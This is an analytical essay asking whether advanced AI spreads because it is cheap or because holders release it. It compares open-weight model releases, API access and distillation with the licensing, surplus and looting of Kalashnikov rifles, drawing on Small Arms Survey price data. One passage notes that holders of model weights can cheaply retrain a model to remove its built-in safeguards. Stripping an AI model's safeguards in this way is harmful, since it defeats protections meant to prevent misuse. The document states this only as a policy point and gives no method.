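# Why advanced AI spreads: low cost or release decisions by powerful actors, compared with the spread of small arms

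## The two explanations and how to test them

A dangerous capability spreads when a means of doing serious harm passes from the few who first had it to many others. Arms control researchers have long studied how this happens with small arms, meaning rifles, pistols and other guns that one person can carry and use. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence. A recent example comes from *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI's running record of AI systems that anyone can download. In October 2026 it reported that one such system, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users.

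There are two competing explanations for how an ability like that spreads widely. The first is that it is cheap enough for almost anyone to make eventually, so nobody can hold it back. The second is that those who already have it pass it on by licensing it, selling it off or giving it to clients.

Assault rifles have spread through both unlicensed copying and licensed production. In Darra Adam Khel, a village in Pakistan's tribal belt, more than 3,000 father-and-son businesses make and sell guns, and gunsmiths copy assault rifles without asking permission. *Workshops and Factories* (Batchelor 2003) put the village's output at roughly 20,000 weapons of all types a year. By contrast, the German company Heckler & Koch designed the G3 assault rifle and licensed manufacturers in 15 countries to make it. Some licensors even hand over a whole factory or production line in working order, which is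 called a "turn-key project".

Factories produce by far the larger volume of weapons. According to the Small Arms Survey's *Multiplying the Sources* (2007), manufacturers that had acquired their technology from someone else made 530,000 to 580,000 military rifles and carbines a year, or 60 to 80 per cent of world production. Seventeen states owned small-arms technology of their own, and the Survey counted 52 that had acquired it. These figures somewhat overstate the support for the release explanation because they include copying. Of the 55 cases of rifle production the Survey found, 35 were licensed, 14 were unlicensed and six were unclear. But many of the unlicensed producers had started with a licence and continued after it expired, so some of what looks like copying began with a release.

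### Cheapness and release

A capability is intrinsically cheap if it costs so little to make, copy or run that actors can acquire it without the consent of those who already have it. Workshop guns are cheap in this sense. According to the Small Arms Survey (2003), making them needs no large investment, wages are low, nobody pays for permits or research, and the premises are often somebody's home. The guns are usually crude, though. A criminal in Santiago could buy a home-made shotgun for $40 or less, but the city's home-made guns were inaccurate and unreliable, and worked only at short range, if at all. A cheap route is therefore evidence for the cost explanation only if it leads to the same capability rather than an inferior version.

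That gap in quality may be closing for guns. In a survey by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, 58 of the 80 governments that replied reported that people were making or using workshop-built small arms in their country. *Unregulated Production* (Vecchioni, 2024) finds that the quality and sophistication of such weapons have risen significantly over the past decade.

A release decision is a choice by a holder to hand over a finished capability, its design, or the means of making it. Small arms have three well-known channels for this:

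- Licensed production is manufacture by another party with the design owner's permission and under its conditions, as when the Soviet Union licensed the Kalashnikov rifle to its closest allies. Manufacture from someone else's design without permission, by copying or after a licence has lapsed, is unlicensed production.
- Surplus is stock its owner no longer needs, which the owner sells, gives away or abandons, or which others loot. The legal trade deals in it routinely: the Small Arms Survey's *Understanding the Trade in Small Arms* counts surplus weapons alongside new ones.
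- Patron supply is a state's arming or equipping of a client for political ends, not mainly for profit. SIPRI's *External support in civil wars and armed conflict* gives the example of Germany and Italy, which sent weapons to the nationalists in the Spanish Civil War. It is an old practice and still common enough that Meier, Karlén and colleagues (2023) have built a global dataset of outside support to warring parties, which covers armed groups as well as states among the supporters.

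Diversion (the passing of supplied goods to someone the supplier had not authorised) and outright theft do not fit neatly under either explanation. Nobody chose to arm the thief, but the thief did not have to make anything either, and could steal only because a holder had built up a stock.

### What it means to have an AI model

An AI model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that make up the model. Anyone who has the file containing them can run the model on sufficient hardware. During training, computers process a very large body of data and gradually adjust the weights to improve the model's outputs. The total amount of calculation this takes, called training compute, is the main cost. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, by Ben Cottier of Rethink Priorities, covers GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in May 2020, and similar models. It estimates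 that the average project of this type spent about 16 times as much on compute as on labour, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 3 to 81 times.

Running a finished model (inference) costs far less than making one. Cottier estimated that one copy of BLOOM, a downloadable model about the size of GPT-3, could generate 150 million English words in a day for $240 of computing.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, so a model can lose that status without changing. A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private and sells access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers. The model stays on the provider's servers, so the provider can monitor its use or cut off access. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, so its developer cannot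 recall it. Developers can narrow a rival's lead by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it gains much of the other's ability with less compute. Distillation needs only outputs, so API access to a closed model can be enough.

"Having" a capability can mean using it through a provider, holding a copy of it, or being able to produce it. A user depends on the provider's continued consent. This is roughly comparable to renting a gun, as criminals did in Chile around 2002, when they could hire an M-16 rifle for a few hours at $280. Someone who holds a model's weights is in a much stronger position. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that they can copy the file indefinitely and retrain the model, at little cost, to get around its built-in safeguards. But to build the model again from scratch, they would also need the training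 code and data, large numbers of specialised chips, and engineers who have done it before.

The number of people at each of these levels differs enormously. In late 2022, Rethink Priorities estimated that hundreds to thousands of people had the resources and talent to run a GPT-3-like model on their own. It was 85 per cent confident that those who had publicly built one were all AI companies with more than $10 million in capital, some of them working with universities or state bodies.

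### Had the holder not released it

Both explanations are consistent with the fact that a capability spread. Telling them apart requires estimating who would have got the capability anyway, and how much later, if its holder had not released it. Low cost is the main explanation if the same people would have got it a few weeks later, and the release is the main explanation if they would have waited decades.

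GPT-3 is an example of how to make such an estimate. DeepMind, a rival laboratory, had a better model seven months after OpenAI's publication, but DeepMind had read the paper, so the gap does not show how close others were to getting there unaided. Cottier, in *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models*, uses the term "multiple discovery" for two actors reaching the same result independently. The likelihood of this affects how much difference any one publication makes. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had not published the relevant papers, it would have taken another six months for anyone else to discover either a model with GPT-3's abilities or the regularities about scale on which it was based, with a 90 per cent interval of one to 18 months. This is one analyst's loose judgement, but it does address what would have happened without publication.

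It also applies only to rich laboratories. A graduate student in 2020 could not have trained such a model with or without the paper. People like that depended on later release decisions. Meta offered approved researchers the weights of a comparable model 23 months after GPT-3, and BLOOM's developers let anyone download theirs. If those developers had kept their weights private, the student would have had to wait until another developer released a model or training became far cheaper.

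Rifles show the same split. In May 2005 Mexico announced that it would make Heckler & Koch's G36 rifle under licence, a plan that included $27 million of German machinery. The army then calculated that it could research, develop and produce its own rifle for $4.4 million, and planned to make 10,000 of them in 2006. A refusal from Heckler & Koch would apparently have delayed Mexico only a little. However, the Mexican rifle looked almost exactly like the G36, and the company was investigating whether parts of the firing mechanism were copies, so Mexico may have relied on the original more than it admitted. An armed group without the backing of a state arsenal could not have developed its own rifle this way, and might have turned to workshop guns or waited for a patron.

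Cost and release decisions both matter in nearly every case, but that observation explains little because it is consistent with a delay of a week or of thirty years. A more informative account would specify the length of the delay for a particular kind of recipient (a great power, a middling state, a firm, an armed group or an individual), since the same release can make almost no difference to a great power and be decisive for an individual.

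Published estimates of the lag in AI measure the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one. This lag resembles the required delay but is not the same thing. Epoch AI put it at about three months in October 2025 and found an average of four months for the period since January 2026. A separate measure of cyber capabilities gave six to seven months in October 2026. These estimates are also uncertain. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

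The larger problem is that every open-weight model is available because a developer released it. The lag measures how quickly developers who release their weights follow those who do not. It does not show how long an individual would wait if all the open developers stopped releasing weights, which could be far longer. It also does not show how fast the open developers would have moved without API access to closed models, whose outputs they may have used for distillation.

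### Controls or preparation

The two explanations point to different policies. If release decisions drive the spread, it is efficient to target the few actors who hold the technology. The Small Arms Survey favours controls on the first transfer of manufacturing technology, with governments treating exports of know-how as strictly as exports of guns, because nobody can take know-how back. The AI equivalents would be limits on which model weights a developer may publish, conditions on API access, and controls on chip sales.

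If low cost drives spread, such controls become less effective as costs fall, and defence is the better investment. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that controlling diffusion becomes less feasible as the number of advanced developers grows. They propose complementing controls with adaptation, which means reducing the expected harm from a given level of diffusion. Examples include repairing software flaws faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

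The two explanations can also apply one after the other. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, expect the developers with the largest budgets to encounter new dangerous capabilities first, and smaller actors to reach them as training gets cheaper. In the meantime, oversight of the large developers addresses the worst risks, and governments can prepare. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this interval an "adaptation buffer". Toner accepts modest efforts to lengthen it but thinks indefinite restriction would fail, because a fixed level of ability gets cheaper to reach without becoming less dangerous. To contain a capability that would let a novice attack a power grid, a government would have to monitor ever more people and ever smaller machines. Toner thinks chip controls make more sense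 for limiting who can build the next frontier model, because that still takes a vast computing cluster.

The disagreement is really about how long restriction can delay the spread of advanced AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan put the delay at a few months at most and conclude that resilience should come first. Part of their evidence is that open-weight models and widespread API access already keep the public within months of the frontier. But those are release decisions, which a government could in principle restrict. Kapoor and Narayanan recognise this, and object that the necessary licensing regime would be onerous and prone to expand. That is a serious objection to restriction, but it does not show that the delay would be only months. They also argue that rivals, especially states,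 can match frontier capabilities within months because the core techniques are well known. This is plausible for a state with strong laboratories of its own. It applies much less to an armed group or an individual, who could not use the techniques unless the cost of training fell a long way.

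## How the Soviet Union licensed the Kalashnikov

The Kalashnikov is a family of assault rifles descended from the AK-47, which a Soviet design bureau finished prototyping in 1947. An assault rifle fires medium-powered cartridges, one at a time or automatically, and one person can carry it with a few hundred rounds. Nobody knows how many Kalashnikovs exist, because secretive governments made most of them. Estimates run as high as 100 million, which Foreign Policy's *From Russia With Blood* puts at ten times the number of any other rifle.

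*How did the AK-47 become the most abundant weapon on earth?*, an extract from the journalist C. J. Chivers's history of the rifle, *The Gun* (2010), attributes the abundance of Kalashnikovs to mass production by "governments that gave them away or lost control of them". Chivers rejects the popular explanation that the gun spread because it is simple, sturdy and easy to use. He suggests that few people would have heard of the same gun if it had come from Luxembourg. This thought experiment proves nothing by itself. The order in which countries began making the rifle is better evidence, because it follows Soviet decisions closely.

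### From one plant to many

Soviet engineers took the basic idea for the Kalashnikov from Germany, as Chivers recounts in an adaptation of *The Gun* for HistoryNet. German forces were testing an automatic rifle with a shortened cartridge in 1942. Soviet troops collected examples as the Germans retreated, and by March 1944 the Soviet Union was producing a comparable cartridge. A great power at war could therefore acquire the concept without anyone's consent.

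Other countries got the finished design from Moscow. When Stalin died in 1953, a single plant in the Urals was making the AK-47. His successor, Nikita Khrushchev, supplied weapons to win friends abroad, and the rifle suited this purpose well. In 1955 the Soviet Union and its European satellites formed the Warsaw Pact, a military alliance with a unified command. That autumn a top-secret memorandum made the alliance's commanders responsible for supplying equipment of the accepted types, which in practice meant Soviet ones. Subsidised plants in Bulgaria, East Germany, Hungary, Poland and Romania later made Kalashnikovs or their ammunition.

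The timing of China's Kalashnikov production depended heavily on Soviet consent. In August 1951 the Soviet army agreed to give China the specifications for eight types of weapon, including an older rifle, and by 1952 it had added manufacturing data for artillery and tanks. It did not share the AK-47, which was still in early production. China began making the AK-47 only in 1956, at Factory 626 in Beian, as the Type 56. North Korea received the technology by 1958, and Soviet military aid to Egypt later grew to include equipment for a Kalashnikov plant.

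In an interview with NPR after Mikhail Kalashnikov's death, Chivers explained that planned economies made the rifle whether or not anyone had ordered it, and in far greater numbers than any standing army needed. The Soviet decisions therefore gave other states the means to make the rifle and created an enormous stock of finished guns that those states could later sell, give away or lose.

### The terms of a licence

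According to the Small Arms Survey, a government that wanted a Soviet licence first had to buy a large number of finished rifles of the model it wanted to make. The two governments then exchanged letters granting the right to manufacture and annexed them to a military cooperation agreement. Moscow gave licences only to its closest allies and usually charged no royalties, though Libya was one of a few exceptions.

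The most important condition, which appeared in every agreement, was that the licensee could make rifles only for its own needs and could export them to third countries only with Soviet permission. Modernising the design also required Soviet permission. Some licences had a time limit. Warsaw Pact members, however, could transfer licensed weapons among themselves.

*Beyond the Kalashnikov* (Pyadushkin, Haug and Matveeva, 2003) reports that the Soviet Union allocated licences to satellite states largely for political reasons, and that economic considerations were often irrelevant. A commercial licensor, by contrast, uses royalties to recover its development costs. Chivers adds that clients with Soviet equipment had to accept relying on Moscow for resupply in a war. This applies more to buyers of finished guns than to licensees, since a country with its own factory needs less resupply.

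The export condition was also less strict than it sounds. With Soviet permission, Bulgaria passed on production licences to Algeria and Tanzania, and Hungary passed them on to Malta and Mozambique. Human Rights Watch's *A Review of Bulgaria's Arms Trade* notes that Bulgaria's arms industry already exported most of its output during the cold war, through a state trading firm called Kintex. Its customers included other Warsaw Pact countries and Communist-backed governments. These exports covered all kinds of weapons, so they do not show how many rifles left the country. They do suggest that the condition mainly gave Moscow a say in who received the guns and did little to limit exports.

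### How the conditions failed after 1991

Moscow could enforce these terms because its licensees depended on it politically. Moscow had very little legal protection. Nobody had patented the Kalashnikov before 1997, so Izhmash, the main Russian manufacturer, could claim no intellectual property in the early designs. Izhmash has since obtained patents in 14 countries, but they cover only its later modifications. In 2007, the Small Arms Survey reported that Izhmash was still waiting for a decision on its patent application in Bulgaria.

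The conditions failed most visibly in Bulgaria. Its army needed few rifles, and Arsenal, the company that made them, depended on exports. Human Rights Watch found that the Bulgarian army accounted for only 2 to 3 per cent of Arsenal's sales in 1997, and that the company sold no weapons at home in 1998. The organisation's report on the country's arms deals, *Bulgaria*, lists forces in Iraq, the former Yugoslavia, Angola and Rwanda among those that obtained Bulgarian weapons in the 1990s. Arsenal kept making the rifles after the Soviet licence expired in about 1999.

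In 2003 the American administration in Iraq invited bids to arm the new Iraqi army. Bulgaria won with 40,000 Kalashnikovs at about $65 each. StrategyPage (2003) reported that a Bulgarian company had won the contract. The price comes from Rosoboronexport, Russia's state arms exporter, which was complaining about Bulgarian competition and is not a neutral source. Moscow had licensed Bulgaria to make the rifles in order to strengthen a military ally, and the United States was now using that production to equip an army of its choosing.

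Russian officials' estimates of the damage from unlicensed production look far too high. RIA Novosti's *Russia accuses Bulgaria over illegal Kalashnikov sales* (2006) quotes the defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, as saying that illegal production in Bulgaria alone cost Russia billions of dollars. The same report gives a Rosoboronexport estimate that unlicensed small arms sold for about $2 billion a year worldwide, with counterfeit Kalashnikovs making up 80 to 90 per cent of the total. Army Technology reported Russia's own figures as a million Kalashnikovs sold each year, of which Russia supplied 10 to 12 per cent. Even if the other 900,000 or so were all unlicensed, each would have had to sell for nearly $2,000 to match the Rosoboronexport estimate. The Small Arms Survey's *What Price the Kalashnikov?* (2007) gives about $180 as the price of a new Russian-made rifle in a bulk order, so the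 estimate looks about ten times too high.

Russia's main difficulty was that it could no longer stop the production. In talks with Russia, the former Soviet licensees generally agreed to pay royalties, but they refused to seek Russian permission for exports, arguing that this would give Russia an unfair commercial advantage. Russia had little to bargain with, because a licensee keeps the drawings, machines and trained workers after the agreement ends. The Small Arms Survey points out that this is a large part of a licence's value to the recipient. A country with its own factory can keep producing guns after falling out with the licensor, instead of depending on a supplier for each shipment.

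A licensor can reduce this risk by handing over less. Russia's 2006 licence to Venezuela ran for ten years, capped output at 25,000 rifles a year and provided for assembly from kits that Izhmash supplied. An importer of kits would have trouble continuing production without the company's cooperation. But customers want to make more of the rifle themselves, and Russia has sometimes agreed. Army Recognition's *More than one million Kalashnikov assault rifles exported since 2000* describes a joint project in India that aims for 100 per cent local production of the AK-203.

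### Counting licences and copies

The Small Arms Survey counted 212 cases, up to August 2006, of one country making another's small arms or light weapons. Of these, 121 were licensed, 51 were unlicensed and 40 were unclear. Soviet or Russian designs accounted for 82 of the cases, and only 22 of those were licensed, while 33 were unlicensed and 27 were unclear. One might expect most of the Soviet cases to be licensed if Soviet decisions spread the rifle. About three-quarters of the cases involving other countries' designs were licensed.

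The method explains part of this. The Survey labelled a case "licensed" only if a source used that word, and "unlicensed" only if a source used a term such as "unauthorised copy". It put everything else in the unclear group. The labels describe the legal position in 2006, so they don't show licences that had lapsed by then. Bulgaria, Poland and Romania, for example, were all frequent unlicensed producers, but the Soviet Union had given them the technology decades earlier.

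China accounted for 17 of the 51 unlicensed cases, even though the Soviet Union had deliberately helped it start making the Kalashnikov. Only one of China's 24 acquisitions was clearly licensed. According to the Survey, some of its licences may have expired and it may never have had others. However, Army Technology reported in 2006 that China was the only country making the rifle with a valid licence, although the Survey also records a Russian licence to India. Who handed over the know-how matters more for explaining the spread than whether a licence was still valid. On that basis, release decisions account for more of the 82 cases than the 22 licences suggest, though the published figures do not show how many more.

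The Survey's estimate of output is rougher still. Its researchers took known production figures from ten licensee states, assumed that a production run lasts 15 to 20 years, and calculated an average of 9,600 to 10,500 weapons a year for each licence. They multiplied this by the 55 cases of rifle and carbine production they had found to get the acquirers' total of 530,000 to 580,000 a year. They then divided that total by earlier estimates of worldwide production, 700,000 to 900,000 military small arms a year, to get the acquirers' share of 60 to 80 per cent.

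The estimate therefore uses ten countries to represent all 55 cases, and it gives a huge Chinese factory the same weight as a small national arsenal. The Survey calls the result a rough estimate. It supports the conclusion that acquirers make a large share of the world's military rifles, but it cannot show how many came from licensed factories.

The Survey puts the number of Kalashnikovs in existence at 50 to 100 million. At the production rates of the early 2000s, the whole world would take 55 to 70 years to make even 50 million military small arms. Kalashnikov production must therefore have been much higher at some point in the cold war, which fits Chivers's account of factories that kept going regardless of demand.

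### The case for cheapness

The military historian Victor Davis Hanson gives the gun itself more credit than Chivers does. In *The World's Most Popular Gun*, a 2011 essay in The New Atlantis, he argues that earlier weapons forced armies to choose between accuracy, rate of fire, reliability, weight and cost, and that the Kalashnikov struck an almost ideal balance. It was made of stamped metal with a few working parts, and untrained people could use it. Hanson counts about 75 million AK-47s against eight million M16s, the standard American rifle from the 1960s. But he also mentions the Kremlin's mass deliveries and Soviet industrial strength, so he and Chivers differ mostly in emphasis.

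The economic evidence for the low-cost explanation is stronger than the argument from design. An AK-47 copy costs about $40 to make in China, according to the Small Arms Survey. Rifle technology is also mature, so established manufacturers can develop their own models without exceptional research costs. The Survey's *Continuity and Change* (2004) counted at least 1,249 companies involved in some aspect of making small arms and light weapons, and predicted that the oldest and cheapest weapons would remain the most widespread.

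Some states have made rifles without a licence from the original owner. China copied the American M16 as the Type CQ, and Iran then copied the Type CQ. Mexico chose a cheaper rifle of its own over a licence for the German G36. If rifles always spread this way, the original owners' decisions would matter little.

However, these examples are weaker than they look. The Chinese unit cost comes from interviews with one former official of the American firearms bureau. It also appears to be the cost of making one more rifle in a working factory, which a newcomer would first have to obtain. Iran and Mexico are both on the Survey's list of countries whose manufacturers held licences for Heckler & Koch's older G3 rifle. Mexico had about 146,000 G3s to replace, and had experimented with assembling another Heckler & Koch model from German parts before it considered the G36. Earlier releases probably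 gave both countries some of the skills they later used to do without a licence.

Yugoslavia is a better test, because the Soviet Union refused to help it after its leader, Josip Broz Tito, broke with Stalin in 1948. Forgotten Weapons' *Explaining the Yugoslav / Zastava M70 Series of Rifles* confirms that Yugoslavia never received a licence or technical data for the rifle. According to Onokoy (2024), *Zastava M64. Part 1. The Unusual History of Yugoslavian AKs*, two Albanian border guards defected in 1959 with new Soviet-made rifles, which ended up at the Zastava arms factory in Serbia. Engineers there took the rifles apart and copied some of the components using sulphur casts.

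Two rifles were not enough, because manufactured parts vary slightly and the engineers could not work out from two examples how much variation each part could tolerate. Tito visited an African country that had received Kalashnikovs as Soviet military aid, and secretly arranged to buy 2,000 of them. With these, Zastava produced a working prototype, the M64. Mass production took longer, partly because some generals thought it excessive to give every soldier an automatic weapon. They changed their minds after watching Soviet troops invade Czechoslovakia in 1968.

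Yugoslavia developed its copy more slowly than Chivers's word "straightaway" suggests. If the number in the prototype's name stands for 1964, it took about five years to get from the first captured rifles to a working design, and at least another four to reach production. That is roughly how long a Soviet refusal delayed a medium-sized state with an experienced arms factory. Even then, Yugoslavia relied on 2,000 Soviet rifles that had reached it by diversion. Without them, it might have gone back to its own assault rifle project, which had begun in the early 1950s with a study of the German original. It would probably still have produced a usable weapon, but later.

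A state without such a factory would have waited much longer, and an armed group could not have done what Zastava did. Low cost therefore explains fairly well why states with arms industries got assault rifles, but much less well how tens of millions of them reached everyone else.

### Why similar rifles did not spread as far

Simplicity and low cost do not seem enough to explain why the Kalashnikov spread so widely. The Small Arms Survey observes that some other assault rifles are almost as easy to manage but never became nearly as popular, and suggests that path dependence may explain the difference. In economics, path dependence means that a product with a small early lead can come to dominate its market, even if rivals are just as good or better, because switching has become expensive.

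An army that switches rifles has to replace its guns, retrain its soldiers and possibly change ammunition suppliers. A country with a Kalashnikov factory also has to retool it. Keeping the same rifle becomes more useful as more allies use it, because they can share supplies. They can't always share ammunition, though, because the AK-47 and its first successor fire a 7.62 mm cartridge, while the later AK-74 fires a 5.45 mm one.

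The Survey gives two reasons for the Kalashnikov's early lead. First, copyright did not protect it, so copying carried little legal risk, which favours the low-cost explanation. Second, large stocks went to governments and rebels sympathetic to the Soviet Union, which favours the release explanation. The Survey does not measure which mattered more.

A comparison with Western rifles suggests that free distribution made the Kalashnikov so widespread. Heckler & Koch licensed its G3 rifle widely, and the Belgian company FN Herstal licensed its FAL to manufacturers in Argentina, Brazil, Nigeria and the United States, among others. Neither rifle came close to the Kalashnikov's numbers, so licensing alone does not seem to be enough. The Soviet system also had subsidised factories that produced more guns than their countries' armies could use, and governments willing to give them away.

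The rifle's quality still mattered once those stocks existed. Chivers told NPR that the chrome finish inside the gun and the rust-resistant coating outside helped it last for decades. A flimsier rifle made in the same numbers would have left far fewer working guns for governments short of money to sell, or for looters to take when states collapsed.

Path dependence also makes it harder to judge what would have happened if Moscow had kept the design to itself, because another rifle might have taken the Kalashnikov's place. Armies that could pay would probably have bought or licensed a Western model, as many did anyway, perhaps after only a short delay. Rebels and poor governments that received free Kalashnikovs would have needed another patron with rifles to spare, and no Western manufacturer was making millions of rifles without orders.

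## What Kalashnikov prices show about surplus and borders

Many of the surplus Kalashnikovs from Soviet-backed factories later reached people whom no government had meant to arm. Few of those sales leave a record, but dealers' prices are easier to find and give some idea of how hard it is for a rebel or a criminal to get a rifle in a particular place. Phillip Killicoat made the first attempt to collect such prices worldwide, in a chapter for the Small Arms Survey's 2007 yearbook.

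Killicoat collected 326 prices from 115 countries for the years 1986 to 2005. Each is the US dollar price at which a non-government buyer could get a Kalashnikov in one country during one five-year period. More than half come from an archive of press and other documents on the black market. Most of the others come from the Survey's own field reports, the American firearms bureau and an investigative journalist who had followed the trade for 15 years.

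| Region | Lowest price | Highest price | Average price | Number of prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | $12 | $500 | $156 | 80 |
| Former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe | $50 | $1,200 | $303 | 55 |
| Americas | $25 | $2,400 | $520 | 47 |
| Asia | $40 | $6,000 | $631 | 81 |
| Middle East | $150 | $3,000 | $869 | 29 |
| Western Europe | $225 | $1,500 | $927 | 34 |

The lowest price is $12, from Angola in the early 1990s, and the highest is about 500 times that, from Japan in the late 1990s. Factory costs cannot explain the difference. A Chinese factory spent about $40 to make a copy, more than three times the Angolan price, so a dealer in Angola could profit only by getting the guns for next to nothing. The Japanese price was about 150 times the Chinese cost. If rifles crossed borders as easily as television sets, traders would buy them where they were cheap and sell them where they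 were expensive until the gap mostly closed. The gap persisted because some buyers lived near large stocks of old guns, while others lived in places where borders and laws kept guns out.

Some of the price variation comes from differences between the guns. About 92 per cent of the rifles in the dataset were second-hand, and Killicoat had no reliable record of their condition. The Small Arms Survey's *Price Watch*, a 2013 study of dealers' monthly prices in Lebanon, Pakistan and Somalia, criticises the use of a single "Kalashnikov" price for this reason. In Pakistan in September 2012, a second-hand Russian rifle cost about $760 and a new one almost $1,900. That difference is large for one market but tiny compared with the gap between Angola and Japan.

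Killicoat's dataset may also contain fewer than 326 independent observations. India and Bangladesh have exactly the same prices in every period, as do Brunei and Singapore, Cuba and Grenada, and Oman and Yemen, possibly because a single regional quote was sometimes used for two countries. The list also classes Egypt, Ethiopia and Ghana as Asian, though moving them to Africa would raise the African average only slightly.

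### What makes a rifle cheap

Killicoat's model treats the price as the point where demand and supply meet. Demand depends on the price (P), buyers' income (I) and their motivation to own a gun (M). Supply depends on the price, the strength of regulation (R) and the other costs of getting guns to market (S). With positive constants a to h, the two equations are:

Demand = −a − bP + cI + dM

Supply = e + fP − gR − hS

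Setting them equal gives the price:

P = (cI + dM + gR + hS − a − e) / (b + f)

The price should therefore rise with income, motivation, regulation and supply costs. Nobody had figures for how many rifles were sold in each country, so Killicoat could not estimate demand and supply separately. He estimated only the price equation, using a panel regression, which uses both differences between countries and changes within them over time. He warns readers to rely on the direction and statistical significance of the results more than on their size.

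Rifles cost more in countries with effective governments, as measured by a World Bank index of how competent each country's bureaucracy is. *Price Watch* supports this, since dealers and other informants in all three of its countries reported that prices rose when the authorities closed markets or pursued sellers.

Rifles cost less where neighbouring countries spent a larger share of their income on their armed forces. This was the most robust supply result, significant in all 16 versions of the regression that Killicoat published. Past civil wars also lowered prices. Killicoat had no count of the guns those wars had left behind, so he used battle deaths since 1960, adjusting for population and giving less weight to older wars. Prices also tended to rise with distance from Moscow, which he used as a rough measure of transport costs.

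The result on borders is weaker than the chapter's summary suggests. No data existed on how porous borders were, so Killicoat used whether a country was in Africa as a proxy. African countries have more neighbours on average than others (3.4 against 2.1), and their borders have a reputation for being easy to cross. The chapter says that being in Africa lowered the price by about $200, but the regressions at the back put the figure between about $290 and $395. Porous borders are a plausible explanation, but the difference could also reflect anything else that African countries share and the model leaves out, such as the weapons that outside powers sent there during the cold war.

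The whole model explains only 7 to 18 per cent of the variation in prices, depending on the version. Killicoat measured motivation by homicide rates, the share of young men in the population, economic downturns and the outbreak of civil war, and none of these had a significant effect. He suspected that some of them raise supply along with demand, so the two effects cancel out.

Monthly prices show that demand does affect prices, at least in the short run. *Price Watch* reports that a Kalashnikov in Lebanon rose from $975 in February 2011 to $1,900 that December, as neighbouring Syria slid into war. A five-year average hides a rise like this. The correlation between Lebanese weapons prices and deaths in Syria was 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match. There was no such correlation in Pakistan, where fighting had already gone on for years when the price data began.

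*Price Watch* also reports that in the Pakistani markets it covered, including one in Darra Adam Khel, a factory-made Kalashnikov cost $1,205 on average and a local copy $148. Little is known about how well the copies work, but buyers would hardly pay eight times as much for the factory gun if they thought the copies were nearly as good. Workshop production had given buyers in Pakistan a cheap rifle, but it had not made factory-made Kalashnikovs cheap.

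Killicoat also found that countries with cheaper rifles ran a higher risk of civil war. The estimated effect is small. A 10 per cent rise in the average world price would cut the risk by about 0.5 per cent. Conflict may also lower prices, though he reports that statistical checks for this did not change the finding.

### Guns supplied and guns leaked

Killicoat suggests two ways in which a neighbour's military spending could make rifles cheaper. In the first, which he calls spillover, a government deliberately passes some of the weapons it buys to rebels fighting a rival government next door. In the second, leakage, soldiers sell their weapons without permission, or rebels and dealers seize weapons from an arsenal.

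Spillover and leakage are very different explanations of why weapons spread. Spillover is patron supply, and so a release decision. Leakage is diversion or theft, which better locks and regular army pay might prevent without any change in foreign policy. Both add guns to the local market and lower the price, so Killicoat's data cannot separate them. The correlation might even have a third cause, regional violence, since governments in violent regions tend to spend more on their armies and those regions tend to be full of guns already.

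*Price Watch* cites informants in Mogadishu who described unpaid government soldiers selling ammunition for cash or exchanging it for khat, a stimulant leaf. African Union troops traded theirs for mobile phone credit. Guns diverted from the government usually cost less than similar ones smuggled from Yemen or from Puntland in northern Somalia, presumably because they hadn't travelled as far.

Official records show only part of the leakage elsewhere. The Small Arms Survey's *Trickle and Torrent* (2006) cites a report that Russia's defence ministry lost 66,679 rifled arms in 2004. It also describes how Yemeni officials traced two AK-47s from a terrorist attack in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, to Yemen's own defence ministry. A trace like that does not show whether an official handed the guns over or someone stole them.

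Later researchers have tried to infer more from prices. Marsh and McDougal (2021), in *Illicit Small Arms Prices*, introduced two datasets, one of individual sales. They intend the data for a method described in McDougal and Marsh, *Inferring Illicit Small Arms Trade Volumes from Price Data*. They predict a rifle's price in a given country and year from demand and authorised supplies, and treat a lower actual price as a sign that illicit guns are flowing in. This could improve estimates of how many guns cross a border, but it would not show who sent them, because a secret shipment from a patron and a lorryload of stolen rifles would lower the price in the same way.

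### Stockpiles left over and looted

The cold war left armies with far more guns than soldiers. East Germany's forces had 1.2 million firearms in 1990, and Yugoslavia's had 3.1 million in 1989. Ukraine still had about 7 million in 2005, or 5.9 for every member of its armed forces and reserves. The Small Arms Survey usually estimates that a well-equipped modern army needs 2.25 firearms per person. On that basis, more than 4 million of Ukraine's guns were surplus.

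Governments destroyed some of this stock. Small Arms Survey (2002) reports that destruction programmes removed more than four million small arms worldwide in a decade. Small Arms Survey (2005) reports that a NATO fund had pledged to help Ukraine destroy about 1.5 million more. A government with surplus guns could sell, store or destroy them, so selling them was as much a release decision as granting a licence had been. Storing them was also risky, because a government could lose them all if the state collapsed.

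In 1997, after many Albanians lost their savings in collapsed pyramid schemes, crowds broke into army depots across the country. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *Unburying guns from Albania's past*, which draws on the Albanian government's strategy for controlling small arms, puts the losses at 549,775 weapons, 839 million rounds of ammunition and 16 million explosives. *Trickle and Torrent* gives a higher figure of 640,000 small arms, citing a UN source. Most of the weapons had come from China and Russia, so earlier releases by those countries had helped fill the depots.

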